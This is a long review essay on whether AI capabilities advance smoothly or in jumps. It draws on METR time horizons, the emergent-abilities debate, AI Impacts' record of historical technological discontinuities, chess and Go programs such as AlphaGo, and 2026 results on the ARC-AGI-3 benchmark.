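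*Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* quotes a related argument from METR's original time-horizon paper. An AI that could do everything human experts can do would have an infinite time horizon, so if anyone ever builds one, the trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* objects that this partly assumes its conclusion, since the current path may never lead to such an AI. The post is more favorable to the idea that an AI able to do a week of real work could chain many weeks together, but notes that this depends on success at real work, which is very different from the tasks in METR's collection.

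Irreversible errors would limit the effect. If one error in a hundred can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the agent in the toy model makes a fatal error about every 10,000 steps, so its horizon can't exceed about 6,900 steps, however well it fixes the rest. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, also treats recovery as the key question, because success falls exponentially with length only if errors are independent and unrecoverable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors.

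So far, agents aren't good at correcting their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents rarely notice their first mistake and seldom recover from it. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, models that try to correct themselves without an outside check don't reliably improve and sometimes do worse. An automatic verifier can help, because a failed test shows that something is wrong. When agents in *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a programming benchmark, received feedback and tried again, they met more of the requirements they had previously failed. However, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on tests of functions that already worked fell from 95% in the second round to 90% in the third. If self-correction causes a jump, it will probably come first in work with good automatic tests.

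### Why competition smooths progress

In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, a 2021 post, Greenblatt tried to explain why progress was smooth on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs. Only about ten advances seemed to account for most of the progress, so he would have expected a visible leap from each. One of them was batch normalization, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network. Removing it would make later systems much worse, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the paper's researchers probably stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record, which left the remaining gains for others to achieve in later papers.

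A verifier that is easy to run strengthens this incentive, because anyone can measure a small gain, prove that it is real and publish it before a competitor does. Greenblatt's companion post, *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, suggests other causes that don't depend on when researchers stop. A system with many parts improves steadily if people work on all of them at once, and many small discoveries average out into steady progress. One commenter added that people tend to find high-impact discoveries early, partly because there are more ways to stumble on them.

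Averaging can hide sudden gains on individual problems. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and a model learns to solve each one overnight. If these gains are spread evenly over 50 months, the score rises by two points a month. But if 40 of the problems require the same missing skill, learning it adds 40 points at once. DeepSeek's training run had this kind of jump when its researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt, because the old limit had kept the model from solving many problems.

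Greenblatt meant his post partly as a warning. If researchers' incentives make benchmark records smooth, then smooth records are weaker evidence that AI will progress smoothly under other incentives. A company that trains one large model every few months and keeps its best systems private has less reason to stop just past the record. Commenters objected that adding small steps to a curve doesn't rule out a large one, and that the early inventions in a technology, such as the first aeroplanes, may bring bigger leaps than later refinements. Others replied that AI already looks like a maturing technology, with many people working on every improvement. The argument from incentives therefore supports smoothness only where many researchers are trying to improve the same measure.

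### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Pass-or-fail scoring can make steady progress look sudden even when it isn't used in training. If a model has to write a ten-digit answer, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a debate on this question. In 2022, Jason Wei, who later proposed verifier's law, and his colleagues described "emergent" abilities, absent in smaller language models, that appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these abilities might be a "mirage" caused by all-or-nothing scoring, because finer measures showed smooth improvement across the same models.

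Some later evidence supports the sceptics. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), scores across 19 models stayed near zero until training used about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then rose sharply. But the weaker models' results could be used to predict the stronger models' accuracy on every step except the last, which was simple division. Errors that build up from step to step would explain this pattern without any sudden new ability.

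Other findings are harder to explain as a scoring effect. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls below a tipping point. The tipping point remained when they used continuous measures. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same moment. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers the most useful result for reconciling the two sides. Models with identical data and settings but different random starting points could show either sudden or steady improvement with size. They fell into separate clusters, even on continuous measures, so some had learned a concept that others had missed. Greater size changes the odds of learning the concept, so an average over many random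 starts could rise smoothly even though each model either has the concept or lacks it. Much of this evidence comes from small or partly retrained models, because training hundreds of large ones from scratch is too expensive.

Most of this dispute concerned models that learn by predicting text, where each word provides a training signal. Verifier training is different because the pass-or-fail verdict also controls how fast the model learns. Plotting the results on a different scale doesn't remove that effect. On a logarithmic scale, the rises from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% are the same size. The toy model takes nearly the same time over each when it learns from demonstrations, but almost ten times as long over the first as the second with plain pass-or-fail training.

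### What would tell the two arguments apart

A single problem that goes from unsolved to solved is consistent with both arguments. Several other observations would help to separate them:

- If pass-or-fail training causes the jumps, they should be more common where a checker accepts only complete solutions, as with answer keys and proof checkers, than where it gives a graded score, such as a program's speed. The argument from competition predicts little difference between these domains if they are equally crowded.
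- If competition is what smooths progress, jumps should be larger on neglected problems and when a well-funded team first enters a field. They should shrink as more teams join.
- Whole-benchmark scores should jump if many problems depend on one missing skill, or if there is a wide gap between the problems a model can practise on and the next ones up. Independent skills, spread evenly over a range of difficulty, should give a smooth average.
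- A jump that comes only from scoring should disappear when researchers measure individual steps or count rare successes over thousands of attempts. A jump from pass-or-fail training should still show a speed-up on those measures, though the rare successes would give some warning of it.
- If self-correction is about to remove the limit on task length, success rates should level off on long tasks instead of continuing to fall. Ord reports that as models improved over the years, they failed less often at every stage, but the shape of the decline hardly changed.

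## What does the record of past technological jumps show?

According to the argument from competition, jumps should be rare where many people are trying to improve the same measure and more common where few are. AI's history is too short to test this on its own, so researchers have looked at older technologies. AI Impacts devised the method of measuring jumps in years of earlier progress and applied it to ships, bridges, explosives and other inventions to find a baseline for AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is still the most detailed collection of such cases.

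### How the researchers chose and measured trends

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes a search for technologies that might have advanced abruptly. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching online images for graphs with sudden rises. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a metric with usable historical data. This left 38 trends in about 21 areas, though the start of the paper gives the number as 37.

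At each data point, a researcher judged whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, then calculated its average rate between two earlier points. AI Impacts did not usually look for curves that fitted better, which sometimes made a large difference. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship sizes grew more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a fixed date, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. More generally, all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had discontinuities, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any. Some of the recorded jumps may therefore mean only that progress didn't follow a simple curve.

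The label "robust" is meant to filter out such cases, but a researcher assigns it by judgment, and the Great Eastern received it. Grace expected many small errors in the data but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three robust events.

### Rare events that supplied much of the progress

Ten events produced robust jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress.

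| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| 1858 | Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 1,335 |
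| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of people and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
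| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Grace lists five more events with robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. Another 48 events put some metric at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend, and often more than a hundred, but that trend was too unclear for the result to be remarkable. Since one event can move several metrics, the 63 events produced 88 discontinuities.

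On average, a trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years, or 0.1% per year, yet these jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in the trends. If you picked a level of performance in one of these trends, there was about a one in seven chance that people first reached it through a large jump. That figure is more relevant than the yearly rate to the worry that AI might reach some particular ability without warning. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps.

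Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. Grace infers that anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Gaps in the data may explain part of the link, because they can make a faster trend look like a jump. A change in rate can also happen without a jump. Growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but no record was ten years ahead of a linear trend through all the records.

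A technology can jump on one metric but not on another. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power for their weight, but there is no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

### How steady progress can release a jump

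Four of the ten largest events involved the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and two of them show how steadily improving technologies can produce a jump. The record for passenger ships rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919, a modified bomber made the crossing at an average of 106 knots. At the ships' rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 361 years instead of ten, so the flight was 351 years ahead of that trend.

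Aeroplanes themselves had made no such jump. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles per hour (26 knots). Grace estimates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But the crossing was about 1,600 miles, and early planes flew a few hundred feet. For sixteen years, planes gained speed and range without affecting the Atlantic record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the fastest aircraft gained about 16 miles per hour a year, with no ten-year jump until 1956. Once planes could fly more than 1,600 miles, all their earlier gains in speed showed up in the Atlantic record at once. The size of the jump depended on how much faster than ships planes had become by then. If range had taken another decade to reach 1,600 miles, the jump would have been larger,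 even though no individual improvement to aircraft would have been larger.

For missiles, physics ties range to speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the farthest it can go is

range = speed² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The previous record for carrying weapons across the Atlantic was 288 knots, set by an aircraft in 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that a missile would have had to cover the ground at less than 2,314 knots to avoid a jump of a century. Fired at the best angle, such a missile has a total speed of about 1,680 metres per second and lands less than 300 kilometres away. Any missile that could cross the ocean in 1957 therefore had to break the record by a huge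 margin. The first one to succeed, the Soviet R-7, probably averaged around 10,000 knots.

Grace points out that people could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and anyone could calculate how fast a rocket had to go to reach another continent. Even with this threshold, there would have been no jump if planes had kept pace with rockets.

Crossing the Atlantic was like a pass-or-fail test, because a plane that came down just short set no record. Plotting range as well as crossing speed would have given years of warning, much as counting rare successes or scoring single steps can for an AI task. But the threshold also mattered in practice, because nobody could travel non-stop by plane from America to Europe until range improved enough. Steady progress in what a machine can do may still produce a real jump in what people can use it for.

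### Did trends jump less when people tried harder?

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they came to the purpose of the work. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, is desirable but isn't the main point. A "performance proxy", such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, comes closer. AI Impacts also separated technical measures, such as the brightness of a light source, from measures of products.

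| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| All other types | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The sixteen trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against an average of 0.7 for the other 22 trends. But the sixteen are far from independent. In the project's public spreadsheet, the heights of structures and the sizes of ships account for 46 of their 73 discontinuities. The Pyramid of Djoser alone counts three times, as the tallest structure ever, the tallest freestanding structure ever and the tallest freestanding structure then in existence.

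Grace asks, but does not answer, whether trends are less likely to jump when people work harder to maximize them. The difference between features and performance suggests they are, and some of the cases fit. The Great Eastern's holds never filled, and its owners sold it after years of losses. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the record altitude was a by-product. Grace suspects such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building. If nobody is competing on a metric, unused possibilities can accumulate until someone has a reason to use them.

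From 1841 to 1909, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest transatlantic passenger liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* finds only one discontinuity in crossing speed during that period, of ten years. The same trend had four larger ones, of 19 to 25 years, after the 1919 flight, when speed seems to have been less of a goal. AI Impacts says this "weakly supports" the idea that neglected metrics jump more. The support is weak partly because the Blue Riband records are also much closer together, with no gap like the fifteen years before Concorde's record in 1973.

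Nuclear weapons seem consistent with the argument from competition, despite the Manhattan Project's cost of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The argument predicts large jumps when a well-funded team first enters a field, and spending on explosives research had presumably been far lower before the project. A sudden increase in effort may make jumps more likely, even if a high level of effort over many years makes them less likely.

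Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the stronger position that large jumps are rare in highly optimized domains. It argues that progress averages over many research streams, so a leap in one often fails to move the total. It also cites Grace for a low base rate of jumps, but that rate doesn't separate heavily optimized trends from neglected ones, so it can't confirm the claim about optimization. The paper accepts that AI progress could speed up greatly in calendar time, but it expects no jump in progress per unit of input, such as research effort.

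The spreadsheet has a column for the researchers' guess, from 1 to 5, at the effort directed at each metric, but only 15 of the 88 discontinuities have scores, all of them in speeds across the Atlantic. Among these, jumps of more than a century have an average effort score of 2.75 and smaller ones 2.71, which is almost no difference. The sheet also lists only trends that jumped, so it can't show whether high-effort trends jump more often than low-effort ones.

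A more complete column scores each jump from 0 to 5 for how fundamentally new its approach was. Of the ten largest jumps, the first telegraph, the 1919 flight, nuclear weapons and the missile score 4 or 5, and the other six score 2 or less. Large jumps therefore did not usually depend on a new principle, which fits the idea that many came from someone deciding to build an unusually large or extreme version of something familiar.

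### Why the dataset can't test the verification claim

All 38 trends are measured numerically, because the researchers could not calculate a jump otherwise. The dataset can show how often measurable trends jump, but it has no hard-to-measure technologies to compare them with, so it cannot show whether being measurable makes jumps more likely.

Most of these trends were easy to measure but didn't allow the fast, repeated attempts that make an automatic checker useful for training or search. Anyone could time an ocean liner or measure a bridge, but each one was expensive and took years to build, so engineers could not quickly build thousands of designs and keep the ones that worked.

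Only two of the trends concern AI, computer chess and the error rate in the ImageNet contest, and neither had a ten-year jump. The neural network AlexNet made a famous advance in the ImageNet contest in 2012, but it was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which AI Impacts had to extrapolate from two years of results. Fast-moving trends can hardly ever have a ten-year jump, so these two results provide little evidence about smaller jumps.

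The way the researchers picked trends also biases the results. They found a large robust jump in 32% of the trends, which AI Impacts treats as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Grace warns that people may spot jumps more easily in some types of trend than in others, so comparisons between types could be biased too. Everyone can see a jump in the height of a building, but a jump in the value that an industry provides could easily go unnoticed.

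### Other ways of counting

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection problem by starting from a Wikipedia list of technologies compiled without jumps in mind. He read about 50 of them and judged that 19 had advanced discontinuously, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors, which gives a base rate of 24% for big jumps.

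He guessed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump, which gave 4 in 50, or roughly a 10% chance of such a jump over the lifetime of a technology. For technologies that do jump, he estimated a chance of about 1% per year, based on an average wait of 88 years before the first big jump, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. For AI he raised the figures to 30% and 2%, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might be a discontinuity. He called this adjustment unprincipled, and critics replied that GPT-3 had followed the existing trend for larger models.

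Sempere's survey includes technologies with no good numerical record, which AI Impacts had to leave out, but it depends on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles. An AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists and found seven technologies that Sempere had called big jumps and AI Impacts had also measured. Only three of the seven showed discontinuities, though all three discontinuities were large and robust. Three in seven is close to Sempere's guess of one third, but seven cases are too few to confirm it.

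One critic objected that some of Sempere's cases went from nothing to something, as with the first flight, or came from fields where few people had been trying to make progress. The critic estimated that when the printing press appeared, copying manuscripts took the equivalent of about 25,000 people working full time, while presumably far less work went into finding a better method. If so, the jump in printing came in a neglected field and is a poor guide to AI, which many people are trying to improve.

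Academic studies disagree about whether technologies jump, largely because they look at different timescales. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) concludes that performance in each technological domain improves exponentially over the long run, and that no earlier study had shown a statistically reliable jump. From year to year, progress looks much less even. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records to track the best electronic components on sale, looking for advances of more than about 26% between one observed year and the next in 29 capabilities. Of 63 episodes of such progress, 49 lasted only one year. On average, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain in the three years starting with an advance.

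The 79% figure overstates how uneven progress was, because every three-year window had to begin with a large gain. The advances are also small by AI Impacts' standard. If a component normally improves by 10% a year, a 26% gain in one year puts it about a year and a half ahead of its trend. Many such steps can add up to a smooth curve over several decades, so the two studies are compatible. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried using market information, including competition between manufacturers, to forecast the next advance in a larger set of 204 capabilities, and it made the forecasts worse. Their model predicted only whether an advance would occur, so this doesn't show whether competition makes advances smaller.

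*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) comes closest to comparing cheap verification with expensive verification. Yin and Wang assembled 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine domains. Some domains have fast automatic scoring, including 2,067 data-science contests on the website Kaggle. In others, such as Formula 1 racing and the search for better superconductors, each serious attempt takes far more time and money. They recorded when an attempt beat every earlier one on the same task.

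In all nine domains, new records came in bursts separated by long plateaus, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. The number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is the rate expected if every attempt were a random draw from the same distribution. It grew more slowly than in direct proportion to attempts, which is the rate expected if each attempt had a fixed chance of beating the record. Yin and Wang reproduce the pattern with a model in which people occasionally try a completely new design and otherwise improve one part of the best design at a time. When people in the model find a new part that works, they move on to the next part, where improvement is easier, so one record tends to be followed soon by others.

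This is evidence against the idea that easy automatic checking makes progress unusually bursty, since Kaggle contests and superconductors behaved alike. The evidence is indirect, because Yin and Wang counted how often records were broken and did not compare how many years of earlier progress each gain equaled. All of their tasks also had a clear metric, so work that depends on human judgment is missing here too. They measured waiting times in attempts, and a plateau of 10,000 attempts could last decades in a laboratory but an afternoon on a computer. Easy automatic checking could therefore make progress much faster without changing its pattern of bursts and plateaus.

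## Did game-playing programs improve abruptly?

Games allow the fast, repeated attempts that ships and bridges did not. A computer can finish a game of chess or Go in minutes, thousands of copies can play at once, and a program can determine the winner from the rules with almost no computation and without error. If perfect verification were enough to cause abrupt progress, the ratings of game-playing programs should show many jumps.

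### Chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association tests chess programs by having them play thousands of games against one another on standard hardware. It publishes Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players gives the stronger one's expected share of the points:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the available points, and one rated 400 points above, about 91%. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the best program's rating as a linear trend from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. It does note a jump of four years' progress in 2008, because the rest of the record was so regular. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years' progress.

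Part of that jump came from the testers moving some programs to a much faster computer just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead from an earlier Rybka. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time. The jump on the Swedish list was also roughly 120 points larger than on other lists that had kept their hardware. The rest of the jump seems to have come from better software.

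The Swedish list covers programs on standard machines, so it leaves out the most famous event in computer chess, the 1997 defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program on the list first passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902.

For years, ordinary computers could have supported far stronger chess than anyone's software achieved. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a later program, would have a rating of about 3000 on an ordinary 1997 computer and would match Kasparov on a model already available in 1994. Programmers closed this gap gradually, though a single much better program might have closed it at once.

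### How AlphaGo got ahead

Go was harder for computers than chess. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and programmers had no good way to judge who was ahead in the middle of a game. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, who like him study risks from advanced AI, Paul Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, or roughly 200 Elo points a year. A stone is a free move that the weaker player receives at the start.

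*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo broke that trend. One neural network learned from 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, rewarded only for winning. The improved copy played another 30 million games, which were used to train a second network to estimate who would win from a single position. When choosing a move, AlphaGo used the first network to pick promising lines of play and the second to evaluate the positions they led to.

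The rules of Go determine the winner only when a game is over. The second network learned from these exact results to estimate the winner from an unfinished position, which provided an approximate check on every move. Its estimates were nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the improved copy, while using one 15,000th of the computation.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

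The last column of the table uses AI Impacts' measure, years of earlier progress. The calculation assumes that Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in DeepMind's tests, was exactly on trend in October 2015 and that the trend would have continued at 200 points a year.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3144 | 6 |
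| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3739 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4858 | 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5185 | 14 |

On these figures, Go programs passed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, but only over several steps. The first and largest step equaled six years of progress at the previous rate, and the next three added about eight more years' worth over the following two years. This looks like a jump followed by a period of much faster growth.

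Within a single training run, progress was smooth. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved steadily from random play and, after 36 hours, overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Self-play avoids the long stall that pass-or-fail training can produce, because every game has a winner, so even a program that plays at random has successes to learn from. The jump in the public record came from one team having better methods than everyone else.

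### How much was computing power and money?

The highest-rated version of AlphaGo in its first paper's main tournament ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, while Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors, the best configuration it supported. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on smaller machines. With 48 processors and eight graphics chips, its rating was 2890, still almost five years ahead of Crazy Stone. With only one graphics chip, the rating fell to 2181, a lead of little more than one year. The single-chip test is probably too harsh, since adding only a second chip raised the rating to 2738. Hardware during play therefore accounts for at least a year of the first jump, and for most of it only if AlphaGo is limited to a single graphics chip.

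Hardware explains less of the later improvement. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, even though it played on one machine with four of Google's specialized AI chips and the earlier version used 48.

In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game takes 200 moves, that is about 390 million seconds of play, or 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed about 1,500 machines, assuming each played one game at a time. The final version used a larger network and played 29 million games over 40 days.

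Christiano revised his estimate of the jump several times during the discussion. He first measured it in stones and got five or six years. He then switched to Elo ratings and got about 16 years of progress, but he expected five of those from the existing trend, which left 11. He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used in play, and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate rating gaps between the strongest programs, and arrived at seven to nine. In a later note he settled on ten. His 11 may be too low, because he dated the baseline program to 2012, while the Crazy Stone in DeepMind's tournament was the 2015 version. Starting from 2015 leaves fewer years of expected progress to subtract and gives the 14 years in the table.

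Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance abruptly, objected to measuring progress in stones. He thought Elo was the obvious measure and suspected that someone had searched afterward for a scale that made the result seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that a stone corresponds to a nearly constant number of Elo points. But switching to Elo doubled Christiano's own estimate, so Yudkowsky had reason to question the choice of scale.

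Adjusted for playing hardware, the jump was probably worth about a decade of progress. Nobody in the discussion worked out how many years to subtract for training costs or the size of DeepMind's team. AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, was a discontinuity.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from AlphaGo. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet "broke trends on Go performance". He concluded that a small technical advance can produce a large leap in ability. Christiano argued that hardly anyone had invested in computer Go, so a company that put in far more engineering and computing than any previous project was bound to beat the record by a wide margin.

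AlphaZero offers a partial test, because DeepMind used the same method for Go and for chess, where many programmers had competed for decades. AI Impacts estimates AlphaZero's 2017 chess rating at just under 3500, reading from a small chart with unclear labels. The best program on the Swedish list was rated 3529 in 2019. The two scales may not match exactly, but AlphaZero seems to have been at most a few years ahead in chess. This fits Christiano's account, since the method and the verifier were the same in both games and the main difference was how much work others had already done. The comparison isn't conclusive because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, DeepMind wanted one simple program that could learn several games rather than the strongest possible chess program.

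### From beginner to champion

Another test of abruptness is how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. The table combines the chess figures with three other AI Impacts estimates, for Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), English draughts (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*) and StarCraft, a fast-paced computer war game (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*).

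| Game | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | about 2019 | about 21 |

Poker took about as long as Go. Popular Science dates the first electronic poker player to 1984 and an unbeatable program for two-player Texas hold'em to 30 years later. The end points of these ranges are not strictly comparable. AI Impacts uses ratings for chess but direct matches for StarCraft, and its StarCraft range ends at a high professional level rather than the world's best. The chess range would be only 40 years if it ended with Deep Blue's victory.

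Even so, programs did not go from beginner to champion within a few years in any game. The final stretch in Go was much faster than the rest. By Christiano's account, programs were at a strong amateur level in 2012, and five years later AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. Someone who followed only matches against professionals would have seen no progress for decades, and then seen programs overtake all professionals in about 18 months.

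The first AlphaGo's lead of 1,215 points equaled six years of progress in Go, but it would have equaled 28 years in chess, where progress was slower. Chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year.

### Exact scores that didn't help

A program can't learn from an exact score if it never earns any points. In the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to go down a ladder, cross a room, get past a rolling skull and reach a key before earning any. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned dozens of Atari games from only the screen and the score. It matched or beat a skilled human tester at many of them but scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge. DQN explored mainly by making occasional random moves, which almost never produce the whole sequence needed to reach the key.

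Programs passed the average human score in 2018, after researchers began to reward them for reaching unfamiliar screens. Another successful approach was to save promising positions and restart from them. The game's scoring and the speed at which a computer could run it had not changed. Earlier programs had lacked an incentive to explore before they scored their first points.

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, was difficult for other reasons. It awards points fairly often, and it runs fast enough for programs to practice for billions of moves. But the dungeon is different every time, a full game can last tens of thousands of moves, and a player can collect points without getting much closer to winning. Even with frequent points and fast simulation, programs that had learned to play lost to programs with hand-written rules in a 2021 competition, and no program came close to finishing the game.

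### Unfamiliar games in 2026

AlphaGo and DQN practised the same games that researchers tested them on. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests a model on small games it hasn't seen. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model receives a coloured grid and a set of legal actions, but no rules, no stated goal and no points for getting closer to the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with the number people needed on their first try.

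General-purpose models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that in the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By July the best verified score was 7.78%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on September 3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

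The size of this jump is hard to tell because there were only about four months of earlier progress to extrapolate. GPT-6 Astra was more than two years ahead of a linear trend of about two percentage points a month, but only about a month ahead of an exponential trend in which scores doubled about once a month. Neither trend is a good model for a score that can't go above 100%.

Some of the rise came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that grew too long. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it in a larger agent system. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also needed a special test setup.

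Zeng and colleagues' system is one way to make up for a missing simulator. It has the model write a program that imitates the game, check that program against what has happened so far, and use it to try out plans without using up real moves. With this system, models older than GPT-6 Astra scored about 99% on the benchmark's public games. Those games seem to be easier than the ones ARC Prize withholds, since GPT-5.6 Sol without the system scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the withheld ones.

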